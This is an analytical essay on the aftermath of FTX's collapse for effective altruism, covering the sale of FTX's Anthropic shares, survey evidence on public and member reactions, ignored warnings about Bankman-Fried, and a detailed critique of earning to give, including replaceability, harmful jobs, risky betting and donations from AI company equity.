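Effective Ventures mattered most to the movement because it was the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, and a claim against it threatened all three. Its settlement removed that threat. But a charity that has already spent a grant can repay it only with other people's donations, so in effect some of the movement's other donors reimbursed FTX's customers.

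### The Anthropic shares

FTX's largest contribution to AI was its investment in Anthropic. In April 2022 the company raised $580 million in a round led by Bankman-Fried, with about $500 million coming from FTX and Alameda. Strom (2026) argues in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* that Bankman-Fried provided much of the company's original funding and that today's campaigners for AI rules are largely the same group of people.

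The size of the round is right, but it came a year after the one Tallinn led, and the shares carried no votes. FTX has also had no stake in Anthropic since 2024. The estate sold about two-thirds of its shares that March for $884 million, with an Abu Dhabi state investor as the largest buyer, and the rest around the beginning of June for $452 million. Both sales were at $30 a share and brought in over $1.3 billion in total, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid.

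The proceeds helped to repay customers. In October 2024 a court approved a plan to pay most of them about 119% of what FTX owed them, valued at November 2022 prices. Someone who had kept one bitcoin on the exchange had a claim of about $17,000, while a bitcoin cost over $60,000 when the court approved the plan.

The estate would have made far more if it had sold its Anthropic shares later. It owned nearly 8% of the company in early 2024. Even if later share issues had halved that stake, 4% of a company worth $1.5 trillion would be $60 billion, several times what FTX owed. This does not excuse Bankman-Fried. His customers had asked him to look after their money, and they would have borne the loss if Anthropic had failed, with no chance of sharing the gain if it succeeded.

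### What the public noticed

Most Americans did not connect the fraud with effective altruism, mainly because they had never heard of the movement. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) collects surveys from before and after the collapse, many of them by Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement. It reports that 233 of roughly 1,200 respondents had come across effective altruism, and only 13 of the 233 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when Rethink asked what it was or where they had heard of it. Organisers of university groups were not very worried about how their campus saw them, rating their concern at 3.8 out of 10 on average.

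These results are less reassuring than they look, because people often claim to recognise a name they don't know. When Rethink Priorities began a larger series of surveys in 2024, with 4,890 American adults, it added checks on whether respondents knew what effective altruism was. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) reports on the next round, which covered about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025. About 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but only 1–2% seemed to know what it was. If 60 of the earlier 233 really knew about effective altruism, the 13 who mentioned FTX would be more than a fifth of them.

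Among Americans who passed such checks, over half had at least a slightly favourable view of the movement, and a sizeable minority had an unfavourable one. But only 1–2% of the 5,600 people surveyed passed, which is about 56 to 112 people. With 80 respondents, the margin of error is about ±11 percentage points, so the survey could easily miss a fairly large fall in the movement's popularity. The evidence on awareness is better. Polls between May 2022 and October 2023 found no dramatic increase in the number of people who had heard of effective altruism, so the scandal did not make it notorious among the general public.

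In October 2026 *The Economist* put the movement on its cover. *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?* (Puel, 2026) describes a special issue with an editorial, a long report and a reply by MacAskill. The majority support that Singer cites comes from this issue. That support is good news for the movement, but it can't show that the movement's name has recovered without answers to the same question from similar people before November 2022. People can also like the idea of giving effectively while distrusting those who organise it.

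Journalists and political opponents remember FTX much better than the public does. Puel's introduction to the movement for French readers begins with Bankman-Fried and says that he hid his wrongdoing behind a veil of virtue. On 5 December 2026 *Fortune* illustrated a commentary by the economist Elizabeth Scharpf with a picture of Bankman-Fried. *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026) extends the charge from one man to an industry. Officials and donors read these writers, so damage to the movement's name among journalists and opponents may matter more than anything a national poll can detect.

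### What members did

People inside the movement were more upset than the public. In a survey soon after the collapse, nearly a third of respondents said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures. Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers (2024) found in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* that average satisfaction with the community fell from 6.99 out of 10 at the end of 2022 to 6.77 a year later.

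A fall of 0.22 is small, but the first measurement came after the collapse, so the comparison misses any immediate shock. People who had left in disgust were also unlikely to fill in the second survey. FTX was also not the only cause of unhappiness, since in early 2023 several women accused men in the movement of sexual harassment.

Someone can tell a survey they are satisfied and still stop giving, so members' behaviour is a useful check on their answers. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2023) therefore looked at donations, pledges and newsletter subscriptions as well as attitudes. Even these are hard to interpret, because technology shares and cryptocurrencies fell in 2022, leaving many members with less to give whatever they thought of Bankman-Fried.

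Over a longer period the movement has recovered. Giving What We Can had just over 7,000 members in March 2022 and passed 10,000 in 2025. eNCA reports that the movement grew steadily until 2022 and then had several difficult years. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism said in November 2026, "We're on an up right now," and pointed to attendance at its New York conference in October. Attendance is better evidence of members' enthusiasm than of outsiders' goodwill, and some people may have come because the White House had made the movement famous.

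Funding also recovered, but it came from fewer donors. If the Future Fund had reached its target of $1 billion a year and kept giving 15% to AI, the field would have received $150 million a year from it, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy committed in 2024. The collapse removed the one donor who might have rivalled Moskovitz and Tuna, and researchers who disliked Open Philanthropy's judgement lost their main alternative.

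### Who had been warned

Leaders of the movement had reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried before FTX existed. In 2018 much of Alameda's staff left after a dispute over his management. *Time* reported in March 2023 that some of them had told senior figures, including MacAskill and Beckstead, that he was dishonest, kept poor accounts, took reckless risks and had relationships with subordinates. According to *Time*, some who heard these complaints treated them as ordinary start-up quarrels.

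The 2018 warnings about Bankman-Fried did not reveal the fraud at FTX, which he had not yet founded, and people could reasonably have thought that angry former colleagues were exaggerating. But four years later Beckstead and MacAskill were helping to give away his money, and MacAskill was vouching for him to Musk. People who had heard such complaints should at least have wanted someone independent to look at his business first.

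Professional investors also failed to discover that customer deposits were missing. Sequoia Capital and a large Canadian pension fund together invested hundreds of millions of dollars in FTX, and they had more right to inspect its accounts than any charity did. Their failure is a fair defence against the charge that effective altruists should have discovered the missing deposits, but a weaker one against the charge that they ignored what former colleagues said about Sam Bankman-Fried's character, since the investors may never have heard those complaints.

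### Inquiries and reforms

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. Britain's charity regulator opened its own inquiry and later concluded that the trustees had acted properly to protect the charity after the collapse.

The movement also changed some of its institutions. MacAskill and Beckstead left the boards of Effective Ventures, which decided to turn its projects into separate organisations with their own boards. A small group of members reviewed how organisations in the movement handled conflicts of interest, whistle-blowing and the choice of trustees, and recommended improvements. Carla Zoe Cremer had proposed protection for whistle-blowers nearly a year before the collapse.

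Splitting up Effective Ventures means that a claim against one project can no longer bankrupt the others. But it left nobody responsible for checking donors on behalf of the whole movement. Each new organisation can set its own rules, and a small charity that needs money has a strong incentive not to check its donors too closely.

Critics inside the movement thought the inquiries were too narrow. In 2024 Rob Bensinger, who works at Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, asked why nobody had publicly investigated how leaders dealt with the warnings. Mintz had looked at one charity and did not publish a full report. The Future Fund belonged to FTX, so its dealings were mostly outside Mintz's investigation. Lawyers had also told many of the people involved to say little while the estate could still sue them. This was sensible advice for each person, but it left other members without an explanation.

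Manifund, the platform that makes many small AI safety grants, revived the argument in 2026 by hiring Caroline Ellison for its administrative staff. Jacobin reports that it hired her "against considerable uproar". A judge had sentenced Ellison to two years in prison, and people who have served a sentence need to be able to work. Manifund's openness also makes misuse harder. Still, the organisation handles other people's money, and the hire gave a strong example to critics who already thought the movement had learned nothing.

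### What one fraud can show

Bankman-Fried's case proves that a donor can use effective altruist causes to gain trust he doesn't deserve. It can't show how often this happens, because the public rarely sees a donor's private messages, accounts and colleagues' testimony. If FTX had survived the withdrawals of November 2022, he might still be admired. Other donors might or might not look worse if their records came out.

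Bankman-Fried's case differs from that of Moskovitz and Tuna. Facebook's shares trade on a public market, so anyone could estimate Moskovitz's fortune. By 2022 the couple had been giving for more than a decade and had avoided putting their names on the gifts. The fraud should make people more suspicious of a young donor with a private company and an eager press office than of rich donors in general.

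The collapse of FTX is also little evidence about AI. Strom points out that Bankman-Fried asked Washington to regulate cryptocurrency and that AI companies now make similar arguments for regulation. But banks, airlines and drug companies have asked for rules too, and each proposal has to be judged by its contents.

The case is more informative about recipients. Few of the Future Fund's grantees investigated Sam Bankman-Fried, and their incentives can explain this without assuming they were greedy. A charity that looked into FTX and found nothing would have wasted its time and perhaps offended its donor, while one that found something would have lost its grant. Almost all the benefit of an investigation would have gone to FTX's customers. Grantees have the same incentive when the donor is honest, and it grows stronger when they have few other sources of money.

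Fourteen years before FTX collapsed, Bernard Madoff's fraud had shown the danger of depending on one fortune. The JEHT Foundation, which funded criminal justice reform, closed soon after his arrest because its donors had invested with him. Its grantees lost their funding, though they had done nothing wrong and most had no connection with Madoff.

A charity could not have audited FTX, but before accepting millions of dollars it could have asked who sat on the company's board and when the board last met. A large donor with a sound company could easily have answered. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, found that many of its businesses had never held a board meeting.

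## Earning to give and the objections to it

Bankman-Fried went into finance after William MacAskill told him about earning to give, which means choosing a well-paid career to donate much of the income. Most people who do this never make close to a billion dollars. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer in Boston, worked for Google while he and his wife, Julia Wise, tried to give away up to half of their income. In December 2022 he told a radio station that they had donated about $2 million in 13 years, half of it to charities GiveWell recommends. If saving a life costs $5,000, that half saved about 200 people.

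Earning to give is older than effective altruism. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* cites John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who told his followers to gain, save and give all they could, provided they did not hurt their neighbours. Friedrich Engels worked in textile manufacturing, which he hated, to support Karl Marx. MacAskill went further than Wesley, arguing that earning to give usually does more good than working for a charity, and that it can be the better choice even when the job does harm.

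### Why a donor might beat a charity worker

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate called Sophie. She can work as a charity doctor in a poor country for $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays $150,000, give away $100,000 and live on the rest. Her donation would pay for two charity doctors instead of the one she would have been.

Sophie can also choose where the money goes. MacAskill cites an estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median programme, and few doctors get to work for the best ones. If a better cause turns up in ten years, a donor can switch to it at once, but a doctor might have to retrain.

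His last argument is about replaceability. Many people want charity jobs. If Sophie turns down a post in which she would save ten lives a week, the charity will hire the next candidate, who might save nine, so her taking the post would save only one more life a week. Whoever took the lucrative job in her place would probably give very little away, so almost all of her donation is money that would not otherwise have been given.

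MacAskill multiplies these advantages together. He supposes that Sophie's money pays for two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good she would have done there would have happened anyway:

2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times as much good

But if the two workers leave another charity, which then has to replace them, Sophie has added fewer than two workers overall. MacAskill allows for replacement in the charity job she turns down but not in the jobs she pays for. The argument also applies only to charities that have plenty of good applicants and too little money, which is true of only some charities.

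### The job that someone else would take

The argument so far assumes that the lucrative job is harmless, but MacAskill also makes what he calls the Strong Claim, that it is often better to earn to give in a "morally controversial" career than to earn less in an innocent one. His examples are petrochemicals, arms and wheat speculation. He argues that if Sophie declines such a job, someone else will take it and do much the same harm without donating the money.

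The following figures are invented. Sophie joins a chemical company for $200,000 a year and gives half of it to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000, so she saves 20 people a year. When an average employee does the job, the pollution from it kills three people a year. Sophie gets 10% more done, so her work kills 3.3. The person the company would otherwise have hired would have given the same charity $2,000, enough to save 0.4 of a life. The difference she makes is:

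20 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 19.3 lives saved a year

The better she is at a harmful job, the more harm she does. If an average worker in the job would cause 200 deaths a year and she is 10% more productive, she would cause another 20, which would cancel out all the good her donation does.

### George and his principles

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who strongly opposes chemical weapons. George is offered a job making them and learns that if he refuses, someone with far more zeal will take it. If only results matter, he should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out something important, because the work would go against the commitments George has built his life around.

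MacAskill accepts that George has a reason to refuse but thinks few graduates are in George's position. Many have no deep commitment against working in finance or oil, and some have not yet formed any deep commitments. Others have a commitment based on a mistake. For example, someone who hates oil companies because they damage the climate might protect the climate better by working for one and funding its opponents. MacAskill's role model is Engels, whose years in a capitalist firm showed how seriously he took communism.

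The reply about mistakes works only if people care only about the outcome. George may want fewer chemical weapons, but he may also simply refuse to make them, and nothing about his replacement would show that refusal to be a mistake. The reply about graduates without commitments is sound, but it implies that the advice suits people best before they have worked out what they object to.

### Sharing in the harm

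The integrity objection concerns the job's effect on Sophie. A separate objection is that she harms other people by doing it, and it hardly matters to this objection that somebody else would have done the same. For example, if a hitman is about to shoot a man, it is still wrong for someone else to shoot that man a moment earlier.

MacAskill replies that taking some jobs leaves nobody worse off. Carbon dioxide spreads its harm over everyone, so if Sophie's replacement would have emitted as much as she does, she hurts no one by taking the job, and her donations help many. He compares her choice to another of Williams's stories, in which Jim can save 19 captives by killing one who would have died anyway, as Williams thought he probably should.

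Wheat trading is harder to defend, because Sophie would make different trades from her replacement and so hurt different people. MacAskill relies on the distinction between intended and foreseen harm. A trader who wants money for charity does not need anyone to go hungry, just as a pilot who bombs an arms factory does not need the civilians nearby to die. He thinks harm that is foreseen but not intended can be acceptable if the good is much larger than the harm.

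His real-life case is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews. But Schindler also ran his factories badly on purpose, and a bank would soon dismiss a trader who did that. Sophie has to do well enough to earn a large salary while doing no more harm than her replacement would, and in many harmful jobs the bonus depends on doing more of the harmful work. One critic with three decades on Wall Street thought the people in mortgage securitisation, the business behind the 2008 financial crisis, could not have undone the damage even by giving away everything they ever made.

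### Whether the donor stays generous

A 22-year-old who plans to give away half of a banker's salary may feel differently at 35, after years among colleagues who spend theirs on cars and houses. MacAskill suggested announcing the plan publicly, so that dropping it would be embarrassing, or even signing a legally binding deed. He also suggested trying the high-paying job for a year or two to see how strong the temptation is, but that would reveal little about a change that takes ten years.

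80,000 Hours says its staff were at first quite worried that people earning to give would abandon their plans, but have since seen many keep to them. That is encouraging, though an advice service probably hears more from people who still give than from those who have quietly stopped. The staff now worry more about the few people who become extremely rich, because someone with a fortune may be tempted to act unethically to protect it. They see little danger of this for an accountant or a doctor.

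### Working for an unjust system

Critics on the left object that earning to give treats an unjust economy as a source of donations. The donor spends perhaps 50 hours a week making a bank more profitable, then donates to relieve some of the poverty that economy produces. Taking the job also signals to other graduates that it is respectable.

80,000 Hours answers that giving away 20% or 50% of an income signals dissatisfaction with the system, since hardly anyone satisfied with it would do so. MacAskill points out that Sophie could spend her money on anti-capitalism if she thought that was the best cause. He also says that his argument works only because the world is so unequal, and that he makes it to bring about a world where it would no longer hold.

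Both replies are reasonable for a single donor, but they barely address the effect of thousands of people following the advice. A disreputable industry has less reason to change if it can suddenly recruit talented and conscientious graduates with ease. Whether this happens depends on how much the graduates' willingness to work there affects the industry's size, which is a question about labour markets.

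### Does someone else really take the job?

Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, doubted the simple version of replaceability from early on. In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012), he pointed out that replacement happens in a chain. If Sophie takes a job, the runner-up takes another one, displacing a third person, and Sophie's true effect is the sum of all these changes.

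Three years later, he retreated from his earlier position and apologised in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). He wrote that an employer may leave a skilled post empty if its first choice declines, and that the first choice is often much better than the second. He regretted that 80,000 Hours had sometimes used replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs. He also worried that it had put people off joining good organisations by persuading them that someone else would do the work just as well.

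Economists approach the problem through elasticity, as Effective Altruism Concepts notes. When more people are willing to do a job, pay falls a little. Employers then create some extra posts, and some existing workers leave for better pay elsewhere. Suppose that a 1% fall in pay makes employers want 0.5% more staff and makes 1% of workers leave. Then:

extra jobs per newcomer = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1) = one third

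On average, every three newcomers replace two workers and add one to the workforce. The table applies this ratio to Sophie's job at the chemical company.

| Deaths a year when an average employee does the job | Net lives saved if Sophie fully replaces someone | Net lives saved if she adds a third of a job |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19.3 | 18.4 |
| 100 | 9.6 | −23.6 |

Replaceability hardly matters for a mildly harmful job, because the donation far outweighs the harm. When the job is very harmful, replaceability determines whether taking it does more good than harm. If the job causes 100 deaths a year, Sophie does more harm than good once there is about a 10% chance that the job would not exist if she didn't take it.

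MacAskill's own account of controversial jobs makes this problem worse, because he says they pay well partly because fewer people want them. If that reluctance keeps pay high, each willing newcomer makes it cheaper for the industry to grow. It is therefore least safe to assume that "someone else would do it" when a job pays a large premium to offset moral qualms.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

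When 80,000 Hours began, its founders led their publicity with earning to give. The idea was simple and controversial, and journalists loved it. By July 2015 the staff were trying to correct the impression this had left. In 80,000 Hours' *only a small proportion of people should earn to give long term* (2015), four of them, including MacAskill and Todd, gave 10%, 15%, 15% and 20% as the share of altruistic graduates open to any career who should earn to give in the long term.

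The main reason was that money had become easier to find than people. Good Ventures planned to spend billions over the following decades, and even research on AI risk, extremely obscure two years earlier, had attracted millions from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. The staff also thought that people who would enjoy a lucrative career were likely to choose one anyway, so anyone willing to do something else should do that instead.

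One member of the movement disagreed and argued that the right share was at least 50%. The actual share was lower than either side wanted. Only 10% of attendees at EA Global, the movement's main conference, planned to earn to give long term. The share among all members could be higher, because conference attendees may be more likely than others to work for the movement's organisations. MacAskill then qualified his advice, because he thought it was risky for the movement to depend on one or a few donors. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research* says the message that effective altruism isn't all about earning to give probably replaced one misconception with another, because someone who reads only that message may decide that nobody should earn to give.

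The advice on harmful jobs changed more. In 2013, MacAskill used arms and petrochemicals as examples of industries where earning to give could be right. In June 2017, he and his colleagues published 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which advises against nearly all seriously harmful careers, even when the benefits seem larger than the harm. They argue that such a job may violate people's rights, that the donor has probably overestimated the benefits, that a similar but less harmful job often pays almost as well, and that the harmful job can damage the reputation of everyone associated with the donor. They list weapons development among the jobs that are probably ruled out, and think oil and gas might belong there too.

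They allow exceptions. They think many philosophers would accept a serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times as large, though the figure ranges from 10 to over 1,000 depending on a person's moral views. If the ratio is lower, they ask whether the harm is a means to the benefit, whether the victims consented, and whether anyone is being exploited.

Their test case is someone in finance who earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 of it to the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves about seven lives a year. They count a dollar spent on bed nets as worth 80 dollars given to random Americans, so the gift does as much good as giving those Americans $4 million. They found estimates that an average finance job does at most about $70,000 of harm a year. The benefit is more than 50 times as large but less than 100 times, so they also ask how the job causes harm. Selling people mortgages they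 can't afford fails because it involves deceit, but beating other professional investors passes because those investors know the risks they are taking.

Today 80,000 Hours says that earning to give is typically not the best way to have an impact, but that many people should consider it. It recommends earning to give only in jobs that are neutral or good in themselves. In June 2026, the site's menu listed eight careers related to AI ahead of "other top paths", which included earning to give. Kaufman has also moved away from earning to give. He left Google in 2022 to work on detecting pandemics through wastewater, and he now expects to do most of his good through his job.

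### What the fraud says about the advice

People who blame earning to give for FTX may mean that the advice permits fraud, that it makes fraud more tempting, or that the reasoning behind it encourages reckless bets.

MacAskill and 80,000 Hours rightly deny that the advice to earn to give permits fraud. His 2013 paper excludes "reprehensible" careers such as drug dealing and contract killing, and the 80,000 Hours article on harmful jobs now lists fraud while earning to give as something to rule out. Replaceability would not have excused Bankman-Fried anyway, because if he had never founded FTX, nobody else would have been ready to take the same customers' deposits.

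The claim about temptation is more plausible. An executive who has promised a fortune to charity can believe that thousands of lives depend on keeping the company going, and may have admirers who believe it too. 80,000 Hours had featured Bankman-Fried on its page about earning to give, and its staff later said they were "ashamed" of having promoted him. Still, one case can't show that donors commit fraud more often than other people. Alex Mashinsky, who ran the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, pleaded guilty to fraud, and he was never a model for earning to give. A proper test would compare fraud rates between founders who had pledged their fortunes and similar founders who had not, but there are probably too few cases to do this.

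### Doubling the money at 51%

The claim about reckless bets concerns people who care only about the average result. It starts from the reasonable idea that a small donor to malaria charities can take more risk with a career or an investment than someone who spends money on personal comfort. The second person gains much less from a second million than from the first, so it makes sense for them to avoid large gambles, while the donor's second million buys about as many nets as the first.

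Bankman-Fried took this to its limit when he said he would keep taking a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning. Suppose 840 small donors each take the bet ten times, independently. On average, one of them will win all ten and have 1,024 times the original stake, while the other 839 lose everything. Together they will have about 22% more to give than they started with, so the charities may be satisfied with the result.

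Now suppose that one donor supplies most of a field's money. Nobody else's win makes up for a loss, and the people the donor funds lose their jobs. Later money also does less good than earlier money. If a second billion dollars does half as much good as the first, doubling the fortune gives only 1.5 times the good:

0.51 × 1.5 = 0.765

Each bet then reduces the expected good by nearly a quarter. This case was much closer to Bankman-Fried's situation, since few other donors could have replaced him.

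A gambler can take advantage of the same odds without going broke by betting less. In 1956 the scientist John Kelly worked out what share of their money a gambler should stake each time to make it grow fastest in the long run. For this bet, the share is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, or 2%. After 1,000 such bets, a typical gambler would be about 22% richer. A gambler who staked everything each time would almost certainly have nothing, but the average outcome would be about 400 million times the original stake because of the tiny chance of winning every bet. Someone who cares only about the average must prefer to stake everything. Most people, including most effective altruists, take this as a sign that the average is the wrong thing to maximise.

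Somebody who is indifferent to ruin loses one of the ordinary reasons for keeping a reserve, which an exchange needs when it holds other people's deposits. That indifference doesn't lead directly to fraud, because a person can be reckless with their own money and still be scrupulous with everyone else's.

### Giving from an AI company

In 2026 the best-known people who might earn to give work for AI companies. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic, for example, matches newer employees' gifts of shares one for one and longer-serving employees' three for one. Few of its staff probably joined only to donate, and many think their work makes AI safer. The hard case is someone who thinks the company is dangerous and works there to earn money to give away.

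Someone who earns to give at an AI company can argue that the company would otherwise hire somebody who gives less. The company's donation match makes each gift up to four times as large, mostly at the expense of other shareholders, who would probably not have given the money away. An employee can also push for caution from inside. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells staff of the leading AI companies that they have rare influence which "may disappear soon", and reports that OpenAI employees won commitments from the company after objecting to its political activities.

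The case against begins with replaceability, which is a weak defence here. AI companies pay enormous sums for the best researchers because the next candidate is not as good. The possible harm is also very large compared with any donation. Canelakes cites an estimate that Anthropic's employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would bring $53 billion in matches. At $5,000 a life, the combined $76 billion would save 15.2 million people, far more than anyone could really save at that price. If the company's work raised the chance of human extinction by *p*, the expected deaths among people now alive would equal the lives saved when:

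8,000,000,000 × *p* = 15,200,000, so *p* = 0.0019, or about 0.2 percentage points

A person who thinks the company adds even one percentage point to the danger can't use the staff's donations to global health to justify its work. Donating to AI safety instead might do better, but only if the grants reduce the risk by more than the company increases it. The same reasoning applies to a single employee, whose shares of the danger and the donations are both much smaller. The work also fails the stricter test in the harmful-jobs article, because the benefits are well short of 100 times the harm and the rest of the world has not consented to the risk.

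Someone who believes that Anthropic makes a catastrophe less likely has a good reason to work there without donating anything. Donations therefore determine whether the job is worth taking only for people who think the company's effect on the danger is very close to zero, since for everyone else the effect of the work matters more than the money.

80,000 Hours has grown warier of jobs at leading AI companies. In *Should you work at a leading AI lab* (2023), it described the top companies as "reasonably inclined towards safety" and thought many roles there were probably among the most impactful in the world. Its staff revised the advice in May 2024 because events had made them more concerned, as Arden Koehler explained in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2024). It now sums up its view as "it's complicated", and warns that some roles might be extremely harmful and that anyone who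 takes a job at these companies must be willing to leave.

Owning shares in their employer makes it harder for staff to leave. A critic who commented on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* recalled that safety researchers had joined OpenAI while its leaders were writing contracts that could take shares away from departing staff who criticised the company. The critic thought some of those researchers came to feel that the company had used them to look trustworthy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, was prepared to lose about 85% of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company later dropped the clause, but even without such a clause, an employee who plans to donate unsold shares has a reason to stay quiet.

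The old worry that donors' generosity will fade applies too. MacAskill suggested a binding deed in 2013, but Anthropic's share prospectus calls its founders' promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Employees cannot take back shares they put into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity, but they can wait years before passing anything on. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes.

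### The forum discussion of December 2025

Members of the movement were already arguing about these donors a year before Anthropic's shares went on sale. On 4 December 2025, in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman wondered whether to draw on his savings to give more right away. Suppose other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. If Kaufman plans to give $100,000 each year, making both gifts this year instead raises this year's budget by 9% and lowers next year's by only 1%. The charity could use the early money to prepare for the larger sum next year.

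Kaufman was right that much more money was coming to AI safety, although most of the 2026 increase came from Coefficient Giving and other large funders, not from Anthropic's staff. Others on the forum doubted the staff would give as much as he hoped. One wrote that very few people under 40 have given away millions after a windfall, and that most find reasons to keep the money. Another feared a repeat of 2022, when people left good jobs to start projects with FTX's money.

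*The funding conversation we left unfinished*, published six days after Kaufman's post, focused less on how much money would arrive than on how it would affect the people receiving it. In the spring of 2022, when FTX's money was plentiful, members of the community had complained of applicants who boasted online that they only had to pretend to care about a cause to get a grant. One programme was offering teenagers $50,000 with no conditions. FTX's collapse ended the argument before anyone had settled it. The author feared that a community used to taking people at their word would attract the same opportunists again, and that members would get used to spending on travel and status.

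A reader who saw the post on another site suggested asking applicants to show original work on the problem before receiving money. That would discourage people who had only learned the right phrases. It would also favour applicants who could afford to work unpaid first, and it would not address donors who expect gratitude.

The new fortunes may even strengthen the case for earning to give in an ordinary job. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post, points out that METR cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation but can take it from an individual without compromising its standing. Such donors can also pay for lobbying, which tax-deductible gifts can support only to a limited extent. A dentist who donates $20,000 a year will never give as much as an early Anthropic employee, but she has no shares that could lose value because of a critical report.
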